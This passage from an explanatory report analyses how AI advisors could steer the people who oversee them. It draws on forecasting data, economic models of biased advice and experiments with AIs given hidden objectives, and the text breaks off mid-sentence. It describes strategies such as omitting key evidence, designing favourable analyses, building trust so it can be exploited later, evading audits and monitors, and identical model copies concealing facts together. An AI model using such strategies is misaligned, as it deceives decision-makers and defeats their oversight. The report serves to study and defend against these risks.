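Dependence can also help the overseer. If approvers look for different faults, so that the treasury tends to refuse projects the planners would approve, the chance of five approvals falls below 17%. It could in principle reach zero, because the five refusal rates of 30% add up to more than 100%. A ministry therefore gains more from an approver with different information and different worries than from another reader of the same briefing. Inattention weakens the safeguard, since five approvers who each let 95%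 of projects through would together pass 77%.

All of this assumes that the advisor's goal is to get something approved. An advisor whose goal is to block something needs only one refusal, so adding decision points makes its task easier. If its slanted advice gives the flood barrier a 30% chance of refusal at each of five independent points, the chance of at least one refusal is 83%. Since the ministry has money for only one project, getting the barrier and the rail link refused might promote the data centre just as well as praising it would.

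### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the best possible level at some tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. Most of the remaining error, they argue, comes from chance in the world, and they call it "irreducible error". In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

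An advisor's ability to steer its overseers depends partly on how well each side can forecast. To get a project through five approvals, the advisor has to predict how people such as a minister or treasury officials will react, and if the world is mostly unpredictable, their reactions will be too. Overseers who can forecast as well as the advisor can also check its predictions.

The most direct test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

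| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, since equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

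People and AI systems also performed about equally well in other comparisons. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, yet he described results like these as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. When the cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places.

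ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research identified as unusually accurate forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October the best AI score was 68.8 and the typical superforecaster's was 68.9. Answering 50% to everything would score 50, and perfect foresight 100.

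This comparison has a weakness that Metaculus avoids. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

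As worded, the prediction has held so far, because a draw is not meaningful outperformance. But the professionals have lost the 20-point lead they held a year earlier. If people really are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, the bots should now level off; otherwise, they should pull ahead. Two nearly level seasons are consistent with both possibilities.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, challenged the idea of a ceiling in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's main reply to the essay. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.) He agreed that some error is irreducible and that forecasting was a well-chosen example, but he saw no reason to set the limit at the level of today's best people. He argued that someone writing in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing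 in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters, and that better methods surpassed the record each time.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that they had never meant a fixed number. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and research done with AI may too. They claimed that, unlike in chess, a huge amount of computation does not give machines a decisive advantage in forecasting, and that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

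This answer makes the prediction harder to test. If every advance in AI also counts as a better tool for people, people working with AI can hardly fall behind AI. It is more useful to ask what the person still adds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI for research, and he now wonders how far AI forecasters still need human supervision. He also disputes the claim that speed gives AI no decisive advantage in forecasting, calling its speed and capacity an enormous advantage because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

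For a ministry, the cost of a forecast may matter more than whether AI or human forecasters are more accurate. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A ministry that gets an equally good forecast from its AI advisor in minutes will rarely commission a human one as well, so it will have nothing to compare the advisor's forecast with. The ministry also needs conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if it funds a rail link. These are harder than most tournament questions, and Alexander lists them among the remaining challenges. Without good evidence of how accurate AI is on conditional questions, an overseer will find it difficult to tell a slanted forecast from a poor one.

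### Persuasion, self-interest and attention

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the self-interest condition critical to their other prediction. They criticise the persuasion tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of those tests, participants talked to an AI and then said whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others they stood to lose only a little, such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity, which people do without an AI persuading them. Neither kind of test shows much about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. A person who stands to lose a house or a job has a reason to ask questions, take time to decide and consult a friend.

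Limiting the prediction to persuading people to act against their own self-interest makes it more plausible, but also leaves out much of what an advisory AI might do. The members of the funding committee are spending public money, and none of them will be flooded if the barrier goes unbuilt or lose a salary if the data centre opens late. A vote for the data centre is therefore hardly against their own self-interest, and the committee could be easy to steer even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about persuasion.

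Acting against one's interest can mean doing so knowingly, as when a pensioner has misgivings but lets a caller talk them into handing over savings. It can also mean doing so unknowingly, as when a customer picks the more expensive of two pensions because the adviser never mentioned the fees. The customer doesn't resist because they see no reason to. Selective advice works in this second way, and researchers have since run an experiment closer to it, in which an AI advised people on investment funds.

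More broadly, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible, and so harder to steer, than is commonly thought. He reasons that communication could not have lasted among our ancestors if it had regularly left listeners worse off, so people evolved ways of evaluating messages, which he calls "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. On his account, most propaganda and advertising changes few minds, and successful demagogues largely tell audiences what they already think.

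Each of these checks is weaker in the ministry. Committee members hold few prior beliefs about grid capacity, which is why they wanted a briefing. The briefing's arguments may be good. The advisor has probably been competent before, and unlike a lobbyist, it has no visible stake in the outcome. More importantly, this kind of vigilance evaluates the messages people receive, so it offers little protection against a letter that nobody mentions. Mercier's argument is therefore better evidence against the claim that an AI could persuade anyone of anything than against the claim that it could steer a busy reader by selecting facts.

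An AI must also get people's attention before it can persuade them. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion is the "easy" part for current AI and getting people's attention is harder. The best evidence of AI persuasion comes from experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot. Outside these experiments, the chatbot competes with everything else a person could be doing. Simon cites an estimate that persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On this estimate AI is cheaper, but by less than one might expect from a system that can argue tirelessly for free.

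Simon is writing about mass influence. Field experiments are the better test of that, because a mass audience isn't paid to listen. An advisory AI is better placed to influence its overseer, who has asked it a question and is waiting for the answer. Scarce attention may even help the AI. The committee turned to an advisor because its members couldn't read several hundred pages per application, and the less time they have, the more they rely on the briefing.

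### How long the decision points will last

The remaining replies concern whether institutions will keep the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They note that hospitals and courts have adopted new prediction methods very slowly. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander objects that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Staff could open a website without needing a hospital board to approve a system.

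Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that counting users exaggerates the change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours is a good measure of economic impact, but it says little about influence over decisions. Alexander gives the example of the American tariffs of April 2025. Press reports suggested that officials might have taken the formula from a chatbot, which the government denied. He notes that one session would have been enough. Informal use also undermines the calculation with five approvers, because they can all come to rely on the same model without anyone deciding that they should or knowing that they do.

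The two sides disagree about control less than their titles suggest. Alexander agrees that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI remains close to human level, but he doubts they would hold against far more capable AI. He compares them to ordinary computer security, where a good password stops a common criminal but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies, which do face such opponents, check whose side their own people are on, and the equivalent for AI would be alignment. Alexander thinks this could be needed soon, because he expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years of his writing.

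In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer his reply point by point because they felt it mostly talked past them. They think self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard.

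The external obstacles can change more easily than this answer assumes. Alexander mentions in passing that AI companies could use a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. A much weaker advisor might do something similar if a ministry asked it how to decide faster. Dropping an approval stage is an obvious suggestion for any funder that wants to process applications faster, as UK Research and Innovation does, and an advisor could make it in good faith. If the ministry cut the number of independent approvals from five to three, the steered data centre's chance would rise from 17% to 34%.

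In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep wanting to hand AI larger tasks from end to end, but they also expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check. They describe their view that institutions will keep people in control as a prescription as much as a prediction. The CRANE network's triage of cybersecurity proposals gives some support to both sides. The network let an AI tool reject proposals that nobody had read, but backed down soon after the press reported it.

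## Mathematical models of advice from a biased advisor

The calculation with five approvals assumed that a slanted briefing persuades each approver 70% of the time. But approvers who suspect a slant will give the briefing less weight, and an advisor that expects this will adjust what it writes. Since the early 1980s economists have used models to work out how much influence the advisor keeps when both sides reason this way. They solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on whether the advisor can lie, hide evidence or choose what to investigate.

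### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the case where the advisor can say anything. Economists call this "cheap talk", meaning that sending a message does not itself reduce the advisor's payoff and that the listener cannot verify the message.

Suppose the committee must decide how much to grant the data centre, from nothing to £100 million. Only the advisor can work out which amount is right given the ministry's goals, and the committee considers every amount equally likely to be right. The advisor always wants £5 million more than the right amount, and the committee knows this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advisor's bias b is 0.05. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual grant and the grant it wants.

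The advisor cannot just report the right amount. If the committee believed its figure, the advisor would add £5 million. The committee would learn to subtract £5 million, so the advisor would add £10 million, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the advisor in effect reports only which of several intervals the right amount falls in. The advisor can report the interval honestly because naming the next one up would produce a grant larger than even the advisor wants.

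Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the cut-offs between the intervals. The committee responds to each message by granting the midpoint of its interval. At a cut-off, the advisor must be equally happy with the grants on either side, or it would misreport amounts close to the line. If the cut-offs are x₁, x₂ and so on, this condition simplifies to

xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) + 4b

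Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, which is £20 million here. Three intervals fit into the range:

| Message | Right amount (£ million) | Committee grants (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| "Medium" | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| "Large" | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

A fourth interval would not fit, because the widths would add up to more than £120 million. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of £1 million allows seven messages, a bias of £10 million allows two, and at £25 million or more the advisor can convey no information.

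In this model, the advisor's bias does not raise the average grant, which stays at the £50 million it would be if the committee knew the truth. But the committee loses detail by discounting the advice. Its typical error (the root mean square) is £12.6 million, compared with £28.9 million without advice. If it let the advisor set the grant, it would overspend by only £5 million each time. A committee that is sure the bias is small may therefore do better to let the advisor decide than to discount the advice. Applying this conclusion to an AI is risky, because nobody can tell from its answers how biased it is.

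The three intervals are also the most informative outcome possible. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the committee ignores the advisor, so the advisor has no reason to make its messages mean anything. The wording of the messages doesn't matter in this model. The names of three football teams would work as well as "small", "medium" and "large" if both sides understood the code.

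### Silence about verifiable facts

In the funding case the advisor left out the grid operator's letter rather than lying about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a second group of models to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published one in 1981. In these models the listener can verify whatever the advisor reports, so the advisor can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

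Suppose every data centre application includes a letter from the grid operator stating a delay of zero to six years, in whole years, with each length equally likely. The committee knows that the letter exists and that the advisor wants the project approved. If the advisor always left the letter out, the committee would expect the average delay, three years. The advisor would then do better to show any letter stating a delay of zero, one or two years. Once it does, silence implies a delay of three to six years, or 4.5 on average, so the advisor also shows letters stating three or four years. Silence now implies five or six years, so it shows the five-year letter too. Only the six-year letter is left, so the committee takes silence to mean six years. Economists call this process "unravelling", and it means the advisor gains nothing by leaving the letter out.

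Unravelling stops if the advisor might have had nothing to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose a project is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and the advisor has evidence of the value with probability q. The advisor shows evidence of values above some threshold and hides the rest. The committee cannot tell a hidden letter from a missing one, so it gives every project with a silent briefing the same value. In equilibrium this value equals the threshold t, because an advisor with evidence of exactly that value gains nothing by showing or hiding it. On a scale from 0 to 1:

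t = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

The numerator adds the average value of projects without evidence to the average value of projects with hidden evidence, weighting each average by how common those projects are. Solving for t gives t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that the advisor has evidence (q) | Share of evidence it hides | Value the committee gives a silent briefing |
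|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 41 points |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 24 points |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 9 points |
| 100% | None | 0 points |

The committee's valuations are still right on average, but it misjudges individual projects. When q is 90%, it values a project worth 5 points at 24 if the advisor hides the evidence. It also values any project for which no evidence exists at 24, although such projects are worth 50 on average. Undervaluing these projects offsets overvaluing the bad ones whose evidence the advisor hides.

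The committee can draw these conclusions only if it notices that the briefing doesn't mention grid connections, and a member who has never thought about them won't. The ministry could help by adopting a standard template that requires every briefing to include a heading on grid connections. The advisor would then have to report the letter or falsely write "none found", which is much easier to catch than an omission because anyone could check it against the annex.

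### Choosing what to investigate

An advisor that can neither lie nor withhold a result can still steer a decision-maker by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full outcome to a judge. The judge is rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction.

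Their numbers fit the ministry well. Suppose 100 projects come up for approval and everyone knows that 30 are good. The committee approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the advisor wants as many approvals as possible. With no analysis the committee refuses everything, since each project has only a 30% chance of being good. A thorough analysis would get 30 projects approved. The advisor does best with an analysis that gives a favourable result to every good project and to three sevenths of the bad ones, perhaps a stress test with rather mild conditions. Then

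P(good, given a favourable result) = 30 ÷ (30 + 70 × 3/7) = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

The committee approves all 60, even though it knows half of them are bad. A slightly milder test would lower the probability that each one is good below 50%, and the committee would approve none.

The committee is no worse off than if it had no advisor. Without advice it refuses all 100 projects and is right about the 70 bad ones. With this advice it rightly approves 30 and rightly refuses 40, which again makes 70. But a thorough analysis would have made it right every time, so the advisor has taken the whole benefit of the information for itself. The earlier models give different results for the same 100 projects:

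| What the advisor can do | Projects approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything, with no way to verify it | 0 | 70 |
| Withhold facts but not invent them, when the committee knows it has them | 30 | 100 |
| Design the analysis, then report the result honestly | 60 | 70 |

The advisor gets most approvals when it has to report honestly, because the committee then has a reason to act on what it reports.

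Auditors could easily miss this kind of steering. Every project with an unfavourable result really is bad, so an auditor who rechecked only the refusals would find no errors. A stricter approval standard would help more than such an audit. If the ministry could bind itself to approve only projects at least 75% likely to be good, the advisor could get at most 40 approved (30 ÷ 0.75). Ten of these would be bad, and the committee would be right 90 times out of 100. The rule would have to be binding, because the committee would otherwise want to approve a project with a 60% chance of being good.

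Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the ban on distorting or concealing results as a key assumption of their model. Lobbyists can often conceal an unhelpful study they commissioned, but an AI model that writes thousands of briefings in the same way may come closer to meeting the assumption, since auditors can measure how often its analyses favour bad projects. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that bringing an advisor's aims closer to the listener's can reduce how much the advisor reveals, which is awkward for developers. In Sobel and Crawford's model, by contrast, closer aims let the advisor convey more.

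### An advisor of uncertain loyalty

All these models assume that the committee knows what the advisor wants, but it may not know what an AI advisor wants. Suppose that 30% of projects are still good and the committee still approves any project it thinks has at least a 50% chance of being good. It now believes there is a 95% chance that its advisor is loyal. A loyal advisor recommends every good project and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones. A disloyal advisor recommends every project.

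When a recommended project fails, the committee revises its trust by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

Trust after one failure = (0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.095 ÷ 0.145, or about 66%

A second failure cuts trust to about 16%. A success leaves it unchanged, because both kinds of advisor recommend every good project. If T is the committee's trust, the chance that the next recommended project is good is

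0.3 ÷ [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9T)]

| Failures seen | Trust that the advisor is loyal | Chance that the next recommended project is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 75% |
| 1 | 66% | 51% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% |

The committee still follows the advice after one failure, though only just, and stops after a second. A disloyal advisor therefore gets just two bad projects approved if failures come to light quickly. But if a failure takes six years to show, as the data centre's would, the advisor may get several more approved before the committee learns about the first.

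Some failures never show. If the committee funds a mediocre rail link instead of the flood barrier, the trains will run, and nobody will see what the barrier would have done unless there is a flood. If people recognise only one bad project in ten, a disloyal advisor gets an average of 20 bad projects approved by the time they recognise the second. If they recognise none and the committee learns only from failures, its trust in the advisor will stay at 95%.

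The committee could also count recommendations. A loyal advisor recommends only about 37 projects in 100 (the 30 good ones and seven bad ones), so an advisor that recommends everything soon looks suspicious. Three recommendations in a row would cut trust to 49%, even if the committee never learned how the projects turned out. But a disloyal advisor could also recommend 37 in 100, choosing the ones it prefers. If the committee cannot see which projects fail, neither counting recommendations nor checking outcomes exposes this advisor, so it keeps its influence indefinitely.

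In this example a single refusal would prove the advisor loyal, because the disloyal one never refuses anything. A disloyal advisor that understood this would speak against a bad hospital project it had no interest in, then use the trust it gained to promote the data centre. Sobel (1985) analysed this strategy in *A Theory of Credibility*. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting their reputation. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended the model to advisors who sometimes make honest mistakes. In both models a disloyal advisor sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. Years of good advice on minor projects are therefore weak evidence that an advisor will be honest about a major one, where it has more to gain.

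*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a loyal advisor may also give bad advice to protect its reputation. In each of the model's two rounds, the right answer is equally likely to be "high" or "low", and the advisor sees evidence that points to the right answer with some fixed probability. A loyal advisor wants what the listener wants, while a disloyal one always wants the listener to lean towards "high".

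In the second round the advisor has no future reputation to protect, so a loyal one tells the truth and a disloyal one says "high" whatever it has seen. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, a listener who fully trusts the advisor and hears "high" will think it 80% likely to be correct. At 95% trust this falls to 77%, and at 50% trust to 60%. A loyal advisor's advice therefore has much effect only if the advisor has a good reputation.

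In the first round, saying "high" makes an advisor look less loyal even if "high" turns out to be correct, because disloyal advisors say it more often. A loyal advisor that cares enough about its future influence will therefore sometimes say "low" when its evidence points to "high". Morris proved that if the concern for reputation is strong enough, first-round advice conveys no information. In the funding case, a loyal advisor that found the data centre to be the best project might recommend the barrier instead, because a disloyal one would have recommended the data centre. A developer that withdraws any model whose advice looks slanted could create the same pressure. Judging advisors by their advice also leads disloyal ones to moderate their bias and helps listeners identify them. Morris found that these benefits could be larger or smaller than the harm.

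People discount advice somewhat differently from how these models predict. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) tested a related model in a laboratory. A hidden pot was either blue or red. An advisor drew balls that matched the pot's colour 60% of the time and recommended a colour to a participant, who then guessed the pot's colour. Some advisors gained from correct guesses, while others gained whenever the participant chose one particular colour. Participants followed the advice only about 75% of the time, although in theory those with no other information should always follow it, since it may be honest and they have nothing better to go on. They followed it less often after the advisor changed its recommendation or repeated the same one for many rounds.

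Participants were more willing to follow an automated advisor. Kamijo and colleagues see this as a way to reduce communication failures. This willingness would help a ministry with a loyal AI, but it would also give a disloyal AI more influence than a human advisor in the same position. Participants who could draw some balls themselves filtered out some of the wrong advice, which suggests that even a little independent information is useful.

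### When a second advisor helps

The committee could also consult a second advisor, a case Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) studied by extending the cheap-talk model. If both advisors want a larger grant than the committee does, hearing both is never better than hearing only the less biased one. But hearing both always helps if one wants a larger grant than the committee does and the other wants a smaller one.

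The result is stronger when the decision has more than one dimension. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that two advisors can then generally reveal everything they know, however much their aims conflict with the listener's. Suppose the ministry must set a total budget and divide it between north and south. One advisor wants the largest possible budget but agrees with the ministry about the division. The other wants all the money to go north but agrees about the total. The ministry can ask the first advisor only about the division and the second only about the total, and neither has a reason to lie. If an advisor's bias affected both quantities, the ministry would have to ask about mixtures of the two.

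*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simplified version with two dimensions, each with two possible values. Participants learned more from two advisors than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether an advisor's interests matched theirs on a given dimension.

A single advisor can also be unreliable on one question and reliable on another. An advisor that gains equally from every funded project cannot be trusted on whether to fund any of them, but it has no reason to lie about which is best. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) study what such strongly biased experts can still communicate. They find that this communication helps a single decision-maker make a better-informed decision, but that the benefit can turn into a loss when several decision-makers respond to one another strategically.

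Battaglini's result holds "generically", so it can fail in special cases where the advisors' aims line up exactly. This would be rare among human experts, but two copies of the same AI model may well have the same aims. A ministry that asks one copy to check another's briefing could easily end up in this special case. Both copies would prefer that the committee not see the grid operator's letter, and each could leave it out without communicating with the other.

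Two recent papers apply this line of work to AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who consults several AI advisors. No single advisor needs to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of the advisors' aims must match the user's (that is, the user's aims must lie within the "convex hull" of the advisors' aims). For example, suppose the ministry values jobs and flood safety equally, while one advisor cares only about jobs and the other only about safety. An equal weighting of the two advisors' aims matches the ministry's, even though neither advisor is aligned with the ministry.

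Now suppose both advisors also favour data centres, with the first giving any data centre a bonus of ten points and the second a bonus of four. Every weighted average of the two includes a bonus of between four and ten points, but the ministry gives data centres no bonus, so the condition fails. Adding more advisors with the same preference would not help. The ministry would need an advisor biased against data centres, and developers who train their models on similar data and ratings may not supply one.

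*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different aims. It finds that when competing AI providers tailor their systems to each user, they end up serving users as well as possible. A similar effect occurs in pricing, where firms that can offer each customer a separate price may lose their profits to competition. In both AI papers, the advisors want to influence what the user does. In debate, which researchers have tested in experiments, two AIs instead compete to win over a judge.

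### Models of advice that pleases the user

The direction of an AI advisor's bias may also vary with the person it advises. Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and whose objective combines accuracy with how well off that person feels. The AI therefore has a reason to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. Its advice can mislead even though it has no other agenda.

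The effect depends on whether users expect the bias. If an AI overstates a project's benefits by ten points for readers who favour it, a reader who knows this can subtract ten. But Egorov and Sonin find that even these readers learn less than they would from a neutral AI, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Readers who underestimate the bias mistake the flattery for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, so the beliefs of people on opposite sides move further apart.

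The model also predicts that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so those who most need help get the worst advice. It further predicts that the distortion matters most when people's preferences and beliefs conflict. Someone who wants a policy to work but suspects that it does not is in more danger than someone who already believes in it. This differs from the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which people hear what they already believe.

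Egorov and Sonin also suggest a way to test real systems. Researchers could vary users' stated preferences and stated beliefs separately and see how the advice changes. They could then estimate how closely the AI tracks the facts, even when they cannot change the facts.

Early evidence on polarisation is more reassuring than what Egorov and Sonin's model predicts for naive readers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people facing one of 30 decisions to a chat with an ordinary AI, a chat with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic (flattering and agreeable), or no chat. The ordinary AI framed its advice in favour of participants' initial inclinations, but on average it brought their choices closer together. It had a statistically significant depolarising effect in ten of the 30 decisions and a polarising effect in only one. The ten were significant at the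 10% level, where chance alone would produce about three significant results among 30, split between the two directions. The chats apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh their slant. A more sycophantic system, or a longer series of conversations, could still have the polarising effect that the model predicts.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who talk repeatedly with a chatbot and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A catastrophic spiral occurs when a user becomes at least 99% confident of something false. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, and they became more common as the chatbot became more sycophantic. Chatbots that made things up at random also caused spirals, but those that made things up to please the user caused more at every level of sycophancy.

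Bayes' rule gives a perfect reasoner some protection against being fooled. A user who reasons this way, starts at even odds and knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its answers can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time (1 in 99). Spirals can be more common than that only if the user is wrong or unsure about how the chatbot behaves.

### When the listener has the wrong odds

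The reassuring results in these models depend on similar assumptions about the listener. Little's (2023) survey of persuasion models covers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the listener also knows the prior odds, such as the 30% share of good projects.

Small errors in those odds can be costly. Suppose 30 projects in 100 are good but the committee believes the figure is 40. It would still refuse everything without advice, and would still be right 70 times. But an advisor that knew about the error could now give favourable results to two thirds of the bad projects, because the committee would calculate

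P(good, given a favourable result) = 40 ÷ (40 + 60 × 2/3) = 50%

In reality, the 30 good projects and about 47 of the 70 bad ones would get favourable results. The committee would approve about 77 projects and make 53 correct decisions, 17 fewer than with no advisor. An error of ten percentage points is enough to remove the guarantee that advice cannot leave the committee worse off.

The error can also be on the advisor's side. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows the share of defendants who are guilty, but the prosecutor is a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. That figure is consistent with many shares of guilty defendants, so the prosecutor must design an investigation that works tolerably well for all of them. A ministry that kept its records from its advisor would put the advisor in a similar position. But an AI that many ministries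 consult about thousands of projects is more likely to be the experienced party.

Even a loyal advisor has a harder job when the listener reasons badly. *Inform and persuade* (2026) considers a doctor treating a type of malaria with a drug that prevents relapses but can be dangerous for patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. The doctor can order a moderately accurate or a highly accurate test for the deficiency, and the patient, who may misread the result, then decides whether to take the drug. In this model, better information can lead to worse decisions, although full information is still best. A well-meaning advisor therefore has a reason to choose evidence for its effect on the patient's decision, and someone who saw only that choice might find it hard to distinguish it from steering.

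The source of the funding committee's 30% starting estimate may matter most. Few members will know offhand what share of large infrastructure projects succeed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the advisor. If the advisor answers 40%, it has raised the committee's starting estimate before writing anything about the data centre. The ministry's own records of past projects would be a safer source, as long as someone other than the advisor calculates the success rate.

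## Experiments with advisors given a hidden or conflicting aim

People may be worse at discounting slanted advice than the listeners in economists' models. Several research teams have tested this by giving an AI an objective hidden from the participant it advises. They then compared the participant's choices with those of people who had a neutral advisor or none. Because the experimenters supply the objective, the results show only how far such an advisor can shift one person's choices in one sitting.

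### Hypothetical purchases and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 233 participants. PNAS published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Each participant worked through three scenarios, which were either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work).

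Every scenario had one best option and three inferior ones. In the financial scenarios, the inferior options were a nonexistent product, one that offered far more than the buyer needed, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, the inferior options were to avoid the problem, vent without reflection, or blame oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

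Each of the three advisors had the participant's personality profile. One was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, and its instructions assigned 100 points if the participant ended up with one particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two inferior options, and none for the best one. The third had the same objective and a list of established influence tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and diversion.

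Advisors with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the PNAS version. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose badly five to eight times as often, which is a different claim. If 30% of people would have preferred the inferior option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to 68%, a little over twice as many people.

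Most participants nevertheless called the advisor helpful:

| Advisor | Called it helpful, financial scenarios | Called it helpful, emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The list of tactics did not reliably increase the shift, and fewer people found that advisor helpful. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation also found an inconsistent link between manipulative cues and changes of mind. A monitor that scans advice for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss an advisor that is just as effective without them. But only about 39 people met each advisor in each kind of scenario, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect from the list of tactics.

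Some participants said, unprompted, that the advisor might have ulterior motives. They had little reason to act on this suspicion because the choices were hypothetical. Nobody bought a tracker or confronted a friend, and changing a rating had no consequences. The experiment also cannot separate selective advice from lying, because an advisor can hardly promote a nonexistent product without leaving a false impression.

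### Choosing the worse of two funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants' choice of fund affected their pay. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest every period. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment plus 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment plus 3% of the final value.

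Because money in either fund grows at the same rate, the better fund is the one with the larger value of

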